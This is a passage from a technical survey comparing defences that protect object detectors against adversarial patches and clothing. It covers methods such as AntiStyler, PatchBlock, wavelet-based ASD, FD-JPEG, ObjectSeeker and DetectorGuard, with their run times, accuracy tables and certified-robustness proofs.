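1. It passes the image and a random-noise picture through the first four convolutional layers of VGG19, an older image network, and computes the Gram matrices of both.
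2. It changes the image so that its style moves away from that of the noise while its content stays the same. Ordinary regions hardly change, but adversarial ones change a lot.
3. It marks the pixels that changed most. Simple filters then remove stray specks and close gaps in this mask.
4. It covers the marked pixels and runs the detector once.

The style step probably takes most of the time, because it needs a neural network and the filters do not. The filters do improve accuracy, however. Averaged over three attacks on Faster R-CNN, mean average precision (mAP) was already 33.6% with the unfiltered mask, and the full method raised it to 36.3%. On clean images, the filters raised mAP from 45.0% to 48.8%, almost exactly the level of the undefended detector.

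The supplement to *AntiStyler* compares the method with several of the defences in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. The table gives results for Faster R-CNN on COCO, with mAP averaged over the same three attacks. The times include running the detector. The test images and attacks differ from those of the benchmark, so the percentages in the two tables are not comparable.

| Defence | mAP on clean images | mAP under attack | Total time (ms) |
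|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 20.6 | 43.2 |
| KDAT | 49.2 | 33.0 | 43.2 |
| NutNet | 40.2 | 28.0 | 45.2 |
| SAC | 48.9 | 29.9 | 78.0 |
| AntiStyler | 48.8 | 36.3 | 92.7 |
| NAPGuard | 46.0 | 31.7 | 384.6 |
| LGS | 41.2 | 28.4 | 713.8 |
| DIFFender | 34.0 | 23.7 | 7,606 |
| PAD | 40.6 | 33.0 | 55,099 |

Again, slower defences are not reliably more accurate. PAD takes 55 seconds and protects the detector no better than KDAT, which fine-tunes the detector's weights and adds no run time. NutNet, which had the highest AP50 in the other benchmark, does worse than SAC, NAPGuard and PAD here, and lowers accuracy on clean images by almost nine points. One reason may be that COCO contains 80 object classes in very varied scenes, so there are more harmless blocks that NutNet's autoencoder cannot rebuild. A developer would be wise to test a cleaning stage on images from the intended camera before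 relying on either ranking.

AntiStyler adds 49.5 ms per frame to Faster R-CNN and 46.3 ms to DETR, a transformer-based detector, so both take just over twice as long. *AntiStyler* describes the resulting 10 to 12 FPS as suitable for real-time use. With a 30 FPS camera, the system could process about one frame in three, which may be enough for a shop where people walk slowly past the camera. The same delay would slow a faster detector by a larger factor.

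The gain also depends on the detector. Over nine patches on the INRIA dataset, AntiStyler raised the average precision of Faster R-CNN from 46.9% to 80.4%, but it raised that of the newer YOLO11 only from 43.4% to 47.2%. It also lowered YOLO11's average precision on clean images by three points. A developer using YOLO11 would gain little in return for the extra delay.

Yankelev and colleagues describe AntiStyler as needing no prior information about the attack. It has no weights to train, but its settings include a cut-off for marking pixels, which they chose separately for each of four datasets. For COCO and INRIA, they used validation images that carried some of the patches from the evaluation. Someone installing AntiStyler on a new camera would probably need a few attacked images to set the cut-off properly.

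### PatchBlock and the claim to real-time use

Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, designed their defence for small computers inside cameras, robots and vehicles. It runs on the ordinary processor (CPU) and leaves the GPU free for the detector. PatchBlock cuts the image into overlapping chunks of about 50 pixels across and measures the mutual information between each chunk and its neighbours:

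I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ]

Here p(x,y) is how often the pixel values x and y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs on its own. The result is zero if the values in one chunk are independent of those in the next, and it is abnormally high around a patch. An isolation forest, a set of decision trees that separates unusual items from the rest, then picks out the most extreme chunks. PatchBlock simplifies these chunks by singular value decomposition, which keeps their main structure and drops the fine detail that makes the patch work.

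Measuring the mutual information takes much of the time. An earlier version compared every chunk with the whole image, so the work grew with the square of the number of chunks. Comparing each chunk only with its neighbours makes the work grow linearly, which reduced the time for this step on a laptop from about 250 ms to 60 ms per image. An isolation forest that calculates its cuts instead of choosing them at random saves further time.

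Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested person detection with YOLOv4 on three machines. The table's frame rates assume that the CPU cleans one image at a time, and the last column gives the delay as a number of frames from a 30 FPS camera.

| Machine | Cleaning time | Images cleaned per second | Delay in camera frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.326 s | 3.1 | 10 |
| Jetson Orin | 0.782 s | 1.3 | 23 |
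| Jetson Orin Nano | 1.384 s | 0.7 | 42 |

They describe these times as feasible for real-time applications. The figures do not support this for a live camera at an ordinary frame rate, especially on the two embedded computers they designed the method for. Even on the laptop, the detector receives each image about a third of a second late, and its own running time adds to that delay.

The argument for PatchBlock depends on using the CPU and the GPU at the same time. While the detector processes one image on the GPU, PatchBlock can clean the next on the CPU, and it handles two to four images together to keep up. This is reasonable for image classification, where the images measure only 224 × 224 pixels. On the laptop, cleaning one such image takes 74 ms and classifying it with ResNet-50 takes 18 ms. If the CPU could clean four images in the time it takes to clean one, it would finish 54 per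 second, nearly as many as the 56 that the GPU can classify.

For person detection, the same assumption gives at most 12 images per second on the laptop, 5 on the Jetson Orin and 3 on the Orin Nano. Latency would also rise. Including the 100 ms needed to collect four frames at 30 FPS, the first frame would reach the detector on the laptop after about 426 ms.

Larger images would make the delay longer. The 416 × 416 person-detection images have 3.4 times as many pixels as the classification images, and PatchBlock took about 4.4 times as long on them. A full high-definition frame has 12 times as many pixels as a person-detection image, so a developer would have to shrink it first or use larger chunks, and either could make a small patch harder to find.

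PatchBlock is nonetheless faster than some comparable methods. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report 0.317 seconds per sample, against 0.431 for ODDR, an earlier defence from the same group, and 1.133 for Jedi. A camera that takes one picture every few seconds, such as one that counts visitors, could use PatchBlock without falling behind. PatchBlock also uses about a third as much energy as Jedi, which matters for a battery-powered camera. Average precision on INRIA rose from 14.28% under attack to 92.86% after cleaning, but these percentages correspond to 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have included very few images.

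## Wavelet decomposition at one level and at several

Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), the wavelet defence by Zhang and colleagues, adds only 0.8 ms to a detector that takes 22.5 ms when it cleans each image once. ASD mostly adds and subtracts the brightness of neighbouring pixels, whereas many of the cleaning stages above run a neural network or a slow search to find a patch. A stronger version runs the detector on four copies of each image, three of them cleaned to different depths, and takes 56.8 ms. Because both versions use the same detector, GPU and attack, the difference between their times is a fairly direct measure of how long the extra detector passes take.

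### How ASD finds the pattern

Adversarial patterns tend to have strong contrasts at many scales at once. Zhang and colleagues made five patches and five clothing textures and compared them with 16 random pieces of ordinary photographs. The adversarial patterns had much stronger details at the five finest of six scales. At the coarsest scale, details in the patches were about as strong as those in the ordinary pieces.

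To measure these details, ASD uses the Haar wavelet, which works on blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. If the top row of a block has the brightness values a and b and the bottom row c and d, the transform replaces them with four new numbers:

A = ½(a + b + c + d)

D^h = ½(b + d − a − c)

D^v = ½(c + d − a − b)

D^d = ½(a + d − b − c)

A, the approximation, is twice the average brightness of the block. The three details compare the right column with the left, the bottom row with the top, and one diagonal with the other. The approximations together form a smaller, coarser image. Applying the same formulas to that image gives the details at the next level. Each value covers 2 × 2 pixels of the original image at level 1, 4 × 4 at level 2 and 8 × 8 at level 3.

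The complete procedure is as follows:

1. ASD converts the image to greyscale, with brightness from 0 to 1. This cuts the filtering to a third, but two colours of equal brightness become indistinguishable.
2. It applies the Haar transform n times. If the height or width is not divisible by 2^n, it pads the image first.
3. For each block, it combines the three details into one intensity, F = √((D^h)² + (D^v)² + (D^d)²).
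4. It replaces each intensity with the average over a neighbourhood of 3 × 3 blocks.
5. It marks every block whose averaged intensity exceeds the threshold θ_i = 2^(i−1)θ, where i is the level and θ = 0.17. The thresholds for the first three levels are therefore 0.17, 0.34 and 0.68.
6. It enlarges the masks of all levels to the size of the image and takes their union, so a pixel counts as suspicious if any level marks it.
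7. It blurs the suspicious regions of the colour image and leaves the rest unchanged.
8. It runs the detector on the result.

The stronger version repeats steps 2 to 8 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, then merges the four lists of boxes using NMS with an IoU threshold of 0.4. When n = 0, there are no details to examine, so that copy is the original image.

The procedure needs a transform that preserves position. A Fourier transform of the whole image shows how much fine or coarse variation the image contains but not where it is. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the wavelet, AP50 against AdvPatch, the printed board, was 55.5% with a Fourier transform and 55.4% with a cosine transform, which is what the adversarially trained detector scores on its own.

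### Two blocks worked through

A block from a high-contrast patch might have 0.9 and 0.1 in the top row and 0.1 and 0.9 in the bottom row. Its column and row details are both ½(1.0 − 1.0) = 0, because both columns and both rows sum to 1.0. The diagonal detail is ½(1.8 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the intensity is also 0.8. This is well above the threshold of 0.17, so ASD would mark the block if it skipped the smoothing in step 4.

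A block from a plain wall might have 0.50 and 0.52 in its top row and 0.49 and 0.51 in its bottom row. The column detail is ½(1.03 − 0.99) = 0.02, the row detail is ½(1.00 − 1.02) = −0.01, and the diagonal detail is zero. The intensity is √(0.0004 + 0.0001), or about 0.02, so ASD does not change the block.

Smoothing prevents a single odd block from triggering the mask. If the block from the patch had eight neighbours like the one from the wall, the average intensity would be about 0.11, below the threshold. With two such blocks in the neighbourhood, the average would be about 0.2, and ASD would mark the area. Smoothing also keeps most outlines out of the mask. A straight vertical edge on a plain background usually runs through three of the nine blocks, so the average is a third of the edge's contrast. ASD marks the edge only if the brightness changes by more than 0.51, about half the full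 range.

The thresholds double from level to level because the approximations do. If each square of the chequered pattern were two pixels wide and lined up with the blocks, every block at level 1 would be uniform and have no detail, so a mask from level 1 alone would miss the pattern. The approximations would be 1.8 and 0.2, which gives a diagonal detail of 1.6 at level 2. This is twice the 0.8 of the finer pattern, and the threshold of 0.34 is also twice the level 1 threshold.

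Performance is not very sensitive to the exact value of 0.17. Between 0.15 and 0.20, AP50 against AdvPatch stayed within about one point of the maximum. It fell to 71.2% at 0.05, presumably because ASD blurred too much harmless detail, and to 80.9% at 0.30. Zhang and colleagues chose the setting on the same attack they used in their timing comparison, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

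The mask misses faint patterns. Noise bounded by ε can change the intensity at level i by at most 2^i ε, which for ε = 8/255 is 0.06 at level 1, far below the threshold. ASD therefore works best on a detector with adversarial training, which handles small changes of this kind. Against AdvPatch, ASD scored 88.0% with adversarial training and 58.8% on an ordinary Faster R-CNN. Low-contrast clothing is difficult for the same reason. In the videos of people in adversarial clothing, ASD without adversarial training scored 85.9% against AdvTexture but only 19.0% against the low-contrast AdvCaT camouflage.

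### Deeper decomposition and more copies

In ASD, "multi-level" can refer to the depth of the decomposition, n, or to level aggregation, in which the detector runs on several copies. The two have very different run times.

Going deeper takes little extra work because each level has a quarter as many blocks as the one before. An image of 416 × 416 pixels, the size used in the tests, has 43,264 blocks at level 1, 10,816 at level 2 and 2,704 at level 3. Three levels together need

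1 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 1.31

times the work of the first. Even with unlimited levels, the total would stay below 1.34 times. At roughly 16 additions and multiplications per block, three levels take less than a million operations, whereas a ResNet-50 backbone needs billions. The 0.8 ms for cleaning probably goes mostly to starting many small operations on the GPU and to blurring the image. By the published algorithm, ASD blurs the whole image and then copies the blurred pixels into the mask, so a large patch should take no longer to clean than a small one.

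Level aggregation is slow because each copy needs its own detector pass. Reusing the wavelet results would not remove any of these passes and would save little time. The masks for n = 1 and n = 2 are intermediate results of the mask for n = 3, so a program could compute all three in a single decomposition. That would take 1.31 units of work instead of 1 + 1.25 + 1.31 = 3.56, but the difference is only a small part of the cleaning time.

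Zhang and colleagues aggregate levels because people appear at different distances. A patch close to the camera covers many pixels, so its pattern shows up at coarse levels, while the same patch farther away shows up at finer ones. Adding coarse levels to a single mask helps with large patches but risks blurring people who appear small in the image. At level 3, the 3 × 3 neighbourhood in step 4 covers 24 × 24 pixels, and at level 5 it covers 96 × 96. A distant person may be smaller than that, so ASD may mistake the person's outline for an adversarial pattern and blur the whole figure. Separate copies avoid this trade-off because the detector can find a nearby person in the deeply cleaned copy and a distant one in a lightly cleaned copy.

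Merging the boxes makes hiding harder, because an attacker has to suppress every good box for the person in all four copies. It doesn't help in the same way against appearing attacks, because a false box in any one copy survives unless it overlaps a more confident box, and one of the copies is the original image with the attack intact. The tests with patches and clothing all used hiding attacks, so the effect on false boxes is still unknown.

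On unattacked images, full ASD scored 96.12% for people, compared with 95.96% for the adversarially trained detector alone. The uncleaned copy probably helps by preserving what the detector would have found anyway. On COCO, which has 80 classes, mean AP over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 fell from 37.4% to 34.9%. A system that must recognise many kinds of object would therefore lose some accuracy as well as time.

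### The price of each step

Zhang and colleagues timed ASD on one RTX 3080 with an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN. The only other defence they timed was FD-JPEG, an older method based on image compression. AP50 is for detecting people under the AdvPatch attack when the attacker knows about the defence. The slowdown and throughput are calculated from the latencies.

| Defence | Latency (ms) | Slowdown | Throughput (FPS) | AP50 (%) |
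|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 22.5 | 1.00 | 44.4 | 55.46 |
| FD-JPEG | 28.2 | 1.25 | 35.5 | 52.59 |
| ASD, one cleaned copy | 23.3 | 1.04 | 42.9 | 78.91 |
| ASD, four copies | 56.8 | 2.52 | 17.6 | 88.00 |

The single cleaned copy raises AP50 by 23.45 points in 0.8 ms, or about 0.03 ms per point. The other three copies raise it by a further 9.09 points in 33.5 ms, or about 3.7 ms per point. Each point from aggregation therefore takes more than 100 times as long as one from the first cleaning. Aggregation can still be worthwhile. AP50 cannot exceed 100%, so the last points are naturally harder to gain, and the extra 33.5 ms may not matter for a system that is idle between frames.

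The first ratio is less certain than the second. Zhang and colleagues report latencies to one decimal place and give neither the number of runs nor the spread between them. If the true difference were 0.4 or 1.6 ms, the first ratio would halve or double, although it would still be very low. The 33.5 ms is large enough that ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to change the conclusion.

These trade-offs have also been measured against only one attack. Full ASD raised AP50 over adversarial training alone by 41 points against AdvTexture, compared with 32.5 points against AdvPatch, but no published score shows how a single cleaned copy performs against adversarial clothing. Aggregation might matter more there, because the texture covers the whole figure and changes scale with it. A developer worried mainly about adversarial clothing can't yet tell how much of the gain would remain without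 the extra passes.

The slowdowns can't be assumed to apply to other detectors, because the tests of ASD on those detectors did not include timings. ASD raised AP50 against AdvPatch from 30.5% to 77.5% on FCOS and from 38.3% to 60.5% on the rebuilt YOLOv8, both with adversarial training. It also raised AP50 from 72.7% to 89.2% on RF-DETR, a recent transformer-based detector without adversarial training.

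### Choosing the levels

The comparison above is between level aggregation and a single copy cleaned at n = 3, which isn't the best single copy. The table gives AP50 against AdvPatch for the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN at different decomposition depths. "All copies" means one copy for every level from 0 to n.

| Deepest level n | One copy (%) | All copies (%) | Detector passes for all copies |
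|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.67 | 74.12 | 2 |
| 2 | 81.46 | 83.64 | 3 |
| 3 | 78.91 | 88.00 | 4 |
| 4 | 67.30 | 88.52 | 5 |
| 5 | 58.99 | 88.34 | 6 |

A single copy at n = 2 reaches 81.46%, which is 2.55 points better than at n = 3, and should take slightly less time. The four copies score 6.54 points higher than this, and each point gained adds about 5.1 ms, compared with 3.7 ms when the baseline is a single copy at n = 3. Two levels are the better starting point for anyone who can run the detector only once.

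The single copies get worse beyond n = 2, and at n = 5 the score is barely above the 55.46% of the detector without ASD. This fits the explanation that coarse levels blur out whole people. Aggregation compensates, since people who vanish from the deeply cleaned copies remain visible in the others. (The descriptions of the single copies conflict. In one place the mask combines all levels up to n, and in another it uses only the details at level n. The latency should be nearly the same either way, because the program has to pass through the finer levels to reach level n.)

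Gains from aggregation flatten after n = 3. The fifth copy raises the score by half a point and the sixth lowers it slightly, but both changes are small enough to be chance. If the 33.5 ms divides evenly among the three extra passes, each takes about 11 ms, so the fifth copy would add roughly 21 ms of run time per point gained.

By the same estimate, the intermediate versions gain little robustness for the time they add. Three copies at n = 2 would take about 46 ms, twice as long as a single copy at that depth, and gain only 2.2 points. The fourth copy then adds 4.4 points for another 11 ms. Two copies at n = 1 do slightly worse than the cleaned copy alone, which suggests that adding the uncleaned copy doesn't help much by itself under attack. Zhang and colleagues did not test sets without the uncleaned copy, such as n = 1, 2 and 3, which might save about 11 ms with little loss of robustness.

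### FD-JPEG

FD-JPEG also targets attacks in the details of the image, but it tries to round the details away everywhere instead of finding the region they come from. It does this by altering a step of ordinary JPEG compression. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) designed it in *Feature Distillation* to protect image classifiers against pixel noise.

JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to describe each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a number called the quantisation step and rounds the result to a whole number. To restore the image, a decoder multiplies by the same step. Ordinary JPEG uses large steps for fine patterns, which people hardly notice. Liu and colleagues instead use a step of 30 for 49 of the patterns and a step of 20 for the other 15, which vary most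 in ordinary images and so probably matter most to a classifier.

Suppose a pattern has a strength of 60 and the attacker's noise raises it to 70. With a step of 30, both values round to 2, and the decoder restores 60. But if the noise raises a strength of 44 to 54, 44 rounds to 1 and 54 rounds to 2. The decoder then restores 60 instead of 30, so the rounding enlarges the change from 10 to 30.

A two-pass mode avoids this error by rounding the image once in the camera, before the attacker adds noise, and again before classification. The first rounding changes the strength of 44 to 30. The noise raises it to 40, and the second rounding returns it to 30. Averaged over six noise attacks on a small classifier, accuracy was 3.5% without a defence, 56% with one pass and 91% with two. Accuracy on clean images fell from 69.5% to 68.5%. When the attacker knew the defence, a larger classifier was only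 10% accurate with one pass, but tripling the steps raised this to 60%.

Neither mode suits printed patches. A patch is part of the scene before the camera takes the picture, so the first rounding comes too late to help. The changes a patch makes are also too large. Noise of size ε can change the strength of a pattern by up to 8ε, and Liu and colleagues show that the rounding step must exceed 16ε to remove that change reliably. On a pixel scale from 0 to 255, noise of 8 requires a step above 128. A patch that turns black pixels white requires a step above 4,080, which is more than the strength of any pattern in an image, so the rounding would erase the whole picture.

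Zhang and colleagues accordingly got poor results in their tests. With FD-JPEG, the adversarially trained detector took 5.7 ms longer and lost 2.9 points of AP50 against AdvPatch and six points on clean images. It also did worse against the other five attacks. Compression reduced accuracy even against the two that use imperceptible noise, probably because adversarial training had already dealt with most of the noise.

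### Why compression takes longer than a Haar filter

Zhang and colleagues attribute ASD's speed to the simple form of the Haar wavelet, which is easy to run in parallel. Each block needs only its own four pixels, so a GPU can process all 43,264 blocks of the first level at once. The levels must run in order, but with n = 3 there are only three.

The cosine transform in JPEG is also easy to parallelise, since each 8 × 8 block is independent of the others. It needs more arithmetic, because each of the 64 strengths depends on all 64 pixels in the block. The Huffman code that JPEG uses to store the rounded numbers compactly is harder to parallelise. It gives frequent values short codes and rare ones long codes. As *Dynamic Partitioning-based JPEG Decompression on Heterogeneous Multicore Architectures* (2013) explains, a decoder knows where one code starts only after it has read the code before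 it. A standard decoder must therefore read the codes in sequence. If the CPU does this work, the image also has to be copied between the CPU and the GPU.

Part of this handicap comes from how the decoder is programmed. *Accelerating JPEG Decompression on GPUs* (2021) presents a decoder that runs entirely in parallel. This works because, with many Huffman codes, a decoder that starts in the wrong place soon synchronises with the correct sequence. A defence may not need Huffman coding at all, because the coding loses no information. A program that only cleans an image could round the coefficients of the wave patterns and transform them straight back into pixels.

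The added time also depends heavily on the set-up. Liu and colleagues originally measured 0.16 seconds per image with their defence and 0.11 without, a difference of 50 ms, on a computer with GTX 1080 Ti GPUs. In the later test the difference was 5.7 ms. Better code might bring FD-JPEG close to ASD's 0.8 ms, but it would not improve its protection against patches.

### Running the four copies together

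Four separate detector passes at 22.5 ms each, plus 0.8 ms to clean each of the three altered copies, would take about 92 ms. The measured time is 56.8 ms, almost 40% less, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. They write that stacking the copies and forwarding them in one pass could make ASD faster still, which suggests the program they timed did not do so.

One possibility is that part of the 22.5 ms occurs only once per image. Loading, resizing and copying the image to the GPU would all be in this category. Let s be the time for such steps and p the time for each detector run. Then

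s + p = 22.5

s + 4p + 2.4 = 56.8

which gives p = 10.6 ms and s = 11.9 ms. So more than half of the undefended latency would be work that the four copies share.

Steps outside the network can easily take this long. *Optimizing Video Analytics Inference Pipelines* (Ghafouri, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examined a system that finds chickens in video from poultry farms. The network took only 6.9 ms of the original 55.8 ms per frame, while preparing the image took 8.8 ms and turning the network's output into boxes took 40.2 ms. Replacing one slow library function and rearranging the code around it cut that last step to 11.4 ms.

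The equations would look the same if the program did stack the copies into a batch. In the batch formula ℓ(b) = αb + β, the fixed time β would be 11.9 ms and each copy would add an α of 10.6 ms. If the copies run one after another, stacking them could shorten the 42.5 ms that the four runs take together, but if they already run as a batch, little more time can be saved on the same GPU. ASD's code is public, so a developer could check which applies before trying to speed it up.

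With perfect stacking, full ASD would take about 25 ms, and the extra copies would add about 0.2 ms per point of AP50 instead of 3.7 ms. If a single image already fills the GPU, the latency would stay near 57 ms.

Measurements on other networks span this range. On a T4 GPU, the network in the poultry system took about 6.6 ms per frame for single frames and 2 ms per frame in batches of 16. The time per frame rose again with larger batches. However, Ghafouri and colleagues used a lightweight segmentation network, and Faster R-CNN needs much more computation.

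*GeoPillars* (2026) reports both outcomes on the same RTX 5060 Ti. Processing laser scans in batches of 24 cut a small detector's time per scan from 9.76 to 8.63 ms but raised a larger detector's from 32.29 to 34.97 ms. The larger detector probably used the GPU's full computing capacity even with a single scan.

The evidence for Faster R-CNN itself is old and rather discouraging. Hanhirova, Kämäräinen and colleagues (2018), in *Latency and Throughput Characterization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Mobile Computer Vision*, ran it in batches on four GPUs. The gain was small on all of them and largest on the Titan V, the most powerful. The older Tesla K40 worked best with batches of two images and became less efficient with larger ones. On the Jetson TX2, an embedded computer, single images already kept the GPU 95% busy. Hanhirova and colleagues partly blame the detector's software, which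 handled batches badly, so a modern version may do better. A single image of 416 × 416 pixels may well also leave some of the RTX 3080 idle, since it is a large GPU for images of that size.

A developer could also run four instances of the detector on the same GPU, one for each cleaned copy. *DeepRT* (2021) tested six networks with four inputs run as four separate instances, two batches of two, or one batch of four. Batching gave higher throughput and shorter execution times, so stacking the copies is the better choice where the detector supports it. Four separate GPUs would bring the latency of full ASD close to that of a single cleaned copy whatever the software, but they would multiply the price of the hardware.

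Stacking also needs more memory, since the GPU holds the intermediate results of all the copies at once. In *GeoPillars*, the larger detector needed 215 MiB for one scan and 4,319 MiB for 24, or almost 180 MiB per additional scan. At that rate, four copies would fit easily on a desktop GPU. On an embedded computer, where the detector shares memory with the rest of the system, the extra memory could be a problem even if the GPU had computing time to spare.

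## Running the detector many times per frame

Full ASD runs the detector on four copies of each frame, and other defences run it ten, 121 or even 2,000 times. The argument for so many passes starts with a weakness of cleaning. If the cleaning stage overlooks the patch, the detector receives the attacked image with no other protection. With many passes, a developer can choose the copies so that at least one cannot contain the patch, and then prove that certain objects stay detectable whatever the patch looks like. Alternatively, the system can change the detector at random for every frame, so the attacker has no fixed network to optimise against.

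### Covering one side of the image

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, describe a certified defence against patches that hide objects. It works with any detector and needs no training:

1. The program places k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal lines across the image.
2. For each line it makes two copies of the image, one with everything on the first side blacked out and one with everything on the second side blacked out.
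3. It runs the detector on all 4k copies and once on the original image.
4. It drops a box from a masked copy if a box of the same class from the original image covers more than 60% of it.
5. It groups the remaining boxes by overlap and merges each group into one box.
6. It outputs the merged boxes together with those from the original image.

On a clean image, step 4 removes most duplicates, and the output is close to the ordinary detector's. With the one-stage detector YOLOR, AP50 on the VOC dataset fell only from 94.3% to 92.9%. Under attack, the detector may produce no box for the victim in the original image, so step 4 keeps the boxes from the masked copies.

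If a line does not cross the patch, the whole patch lies on one side of it, and blacking out that side removes every pixel the attacker controls. One such line is enough to give a copy without the patch, so the defender doesn't need to know the patch's position, shape or size. With 30 lines in each direction, neighbouring lines are about 3.2% of the image width apart. A square patch that fills 1% of a square image is 10% as wide as the image, so it crosses at most four vertical and four horizontal lines. At least 52 of the 60 lines therefore give a copy without the patch.

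Many of these copies also leave out the object. If a person stands to the left of the patch, a vertical line between them gives a copy that shows the whole person and none of the patch. If the patch is on the person's chest, no line separates the two, and the best copy may show only the head or the legs. The detector then has to recognise the person from that part. Extra lines help because they pass closer to the edge of the patch and leave more of the person visible.

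### What the proof guarantees

The attacker still influences the original image and every copy that shows the patch, and could try to create boxes that delete a good one in step 4. Xiang and colleagues prove that this has a limit. A box from the original image can delete a good box only by covering more than 60% of it, so it usually covers part of the object too. Merging in step 5 can only enlarge a box. If b is the box from a patch-free copy and g is the true box, the output always contains a box that covers more than this share of the object:

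(0.6|b| − |b \ g|) / |g|

Here |b| is the area of b, and b \ g is the part of b outside the true box. Suppose the object fills 10,000 pixels and the detector's box on the patch-free copy covers 5,000 pixels, 500 of them outside the object. The guaranteed share is (3,000 − 500) / 10,000, or 25%.

An object counts as certified if the guaranteed share exceeds a chosen threshold for every allowed position of the patch. The usual threshold is zero, so any box of the right class that touches the object is enough, even one around the entire image. The certificate covers hiding attacks with one patch of a stated size and shape, including attacks by someone who knows the defence. It doesn't cover false boxes or the accuracy of the box's edges. A stricter variant guarantees an IoU above 0.5, but only against patches some distance from the object. With YOLOR, this variant certified 48.3% of the objects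 in VOC and 37.8% of those in COCO.

The calculation also needs the true boxes, so researchers can carry it out only on labelled test images. It gives the operator an estimate of how many objects no permitted patch could hide, but it cannot be used on the road to check whether the proof covers a particular pedestrian.

### DetectorGuard

An earlier design, by Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, runs the ordinary detector only once. A second network estimates how likely each position in the image is to contain an object. Each of its features depends on a small window of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a limited number of them. Along one side of the patch, that number is at most

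⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

where p is the width of the patch, r the width of the window, s the step from one window to the next, and the brackets mean rounding up. With a 32-pixel patch, 33-pixel windows and steps of 8 pixels, the limit is eight features. The network then clips or masks extreme features so that a few corrupted ones cannot decide the result.

Finally, the program checks whether the detector's boxes account for every place where the second network finds an object. It outputs the boxes if they do and raises an alarm if they don't. A box where the second network finds nothing triggers no alarm, so the second network's misses don't reduce accuracy on clean images.

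DetectorGuard takes about twice as long as the undefended detector. Its certificate covers attacks that use one patch to hide an object. For a certified object, the system will either detect part of the object or raise an alarm, but the certificate doesn't guarantee the correct class. After an alarm, the next system has to act without reliable boxes. When Xiang and colleagues tested DetectorGuard with YOLOR, it raised false alarms on 5.2% of clean VOC images, 2.4% of COCO images and 0.2% of images from KITTI, a driving dataset. At 30 FPS, a 0.2% rate means a false alarm about every 17 seconds.

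The table gives certified recall, the percentage of all true objects that each certificate covers, for YOLOR against a square patch filling 1% of the image. "Far" means the patch is more than 10% of the image's height and width away from the object.

| Dataset | Defence | Far from the object | Close to it | On the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
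| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 |
| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 24.2 | 8.3 | 0.7 |

ObjectSeeker certifies more objects in every case, and it also guarantees their class. Both defences do poorly when the patch is on the object, which is how most attackers hide people and signs. This is partly unavoidable, because 47.2% of objects in COCO are smaller than the patch, so it can cover them completely.

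### Passes, processors and additional patches

ObjectSeeker needs 4k + 1 detector passes per frame, where k is the number of lines in each direction. The default of k = 30, which Zheng and colleagues also use in their benchmark, gives 121 passes. Certified recall hardly improves beyond that k. DetectorGuard is the better choice when the time budget is below about 20 times that of the undefended detector, because it certifies more objects. Twenty passes would allow ObjectSeeker only four lines in each direction.

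The copies are independent, so they can be split among several GPUs. Xiang and colleagues timed ObjectSeeker with k = 10, which requires 41 passes per image, on images 1,280 pixels in size. Each image took 770.6 ms on one RTX A4000 and 117.4 ms on eight. The speed-up is 6.6 times instead of 8 largely because 41 passes do not divide evenly among eight GPUs. At least one GPU has to run six passes, which take about 113 ms at 18.8 ms each.

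Reducing the images to 640 pixels cut the time on eight GPUs to about 40 ms, while certified recall fell only from 58.8% to 58.4%. At 320 pixels, recall fell to 41.2%. A time of 40 ms would be fast enough for a 25 FPS camera, but an operator would have to dedicate eight GPUs to it. At the same rate per pass, a 1,280-pixel image with the default k = 30 would take about 2.3 seconds on one GPU and 300 ms on eight. Xiang and colleagues suggest using the defence on recorded video, or on a subset of frames if the system must respond in real time.

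Guarding against a second patch takes much more computation. If the patches lie on opposite sides of the object, no single line removes both, so the program has to combine masks in pairs. With 30 lines in each direction, there are 120 single masks. Adding all the pairs brings the total to 4,590 copies, after leaving out duplicates and fully black ones. Three patches would need about 57,000. Zheng and colleagues call this growth a significant barrier to wider use.

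Xiang and colleagues tried pairs of masks on 200 VOC images, starting from 40 single masks and using patches half as large as before. Certified recall was 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for patches on the object. These figures are not fully proven, because the researchers sampled only one in 2,500 pairs of positions. Checking every pair would have taken too long.

### Median smoothing over noisy copies

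Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, certify detectors against faint noise instead of patches. Their program makes 2,000 copies of the image and adds different random noise to each. A denoising network cleans every copy before the detector runs on it. The program then sorts the boxes to line up those for the same object, and outputs the median position of each edge.

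The median is hard to shift because a faint attack changes the spread of results only slightly. The size of the attack is its l2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes in colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. If this is below ε and the added noise has a standard deviation of σ, the median under attack must lie between two percentiles of the results without the attack:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

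Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Chiang and colleagues use ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If the left edge of a box stays between pixels 100 and 104 across that range, no permitted attack can move it outside those limits. A box is certified if its class is the same across the range and the worst combination of edges still overlaps the true box with an IoU above 0.5. The percentiles are estimated from a sample, so each bound holds with 99.999% confidence.

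This certificate covers both class and location, but only against very small attacks. Turning one black pixel white has an l2 norm of √3, or about 1.73, which is nearly five times the limit. The usual pixel noise of 8/255, applied to a whole image of 416 × 416 pixels, can reach a norm of 22.6. The proof therefore doesn't cover printed patches or ordinary noise attacks.

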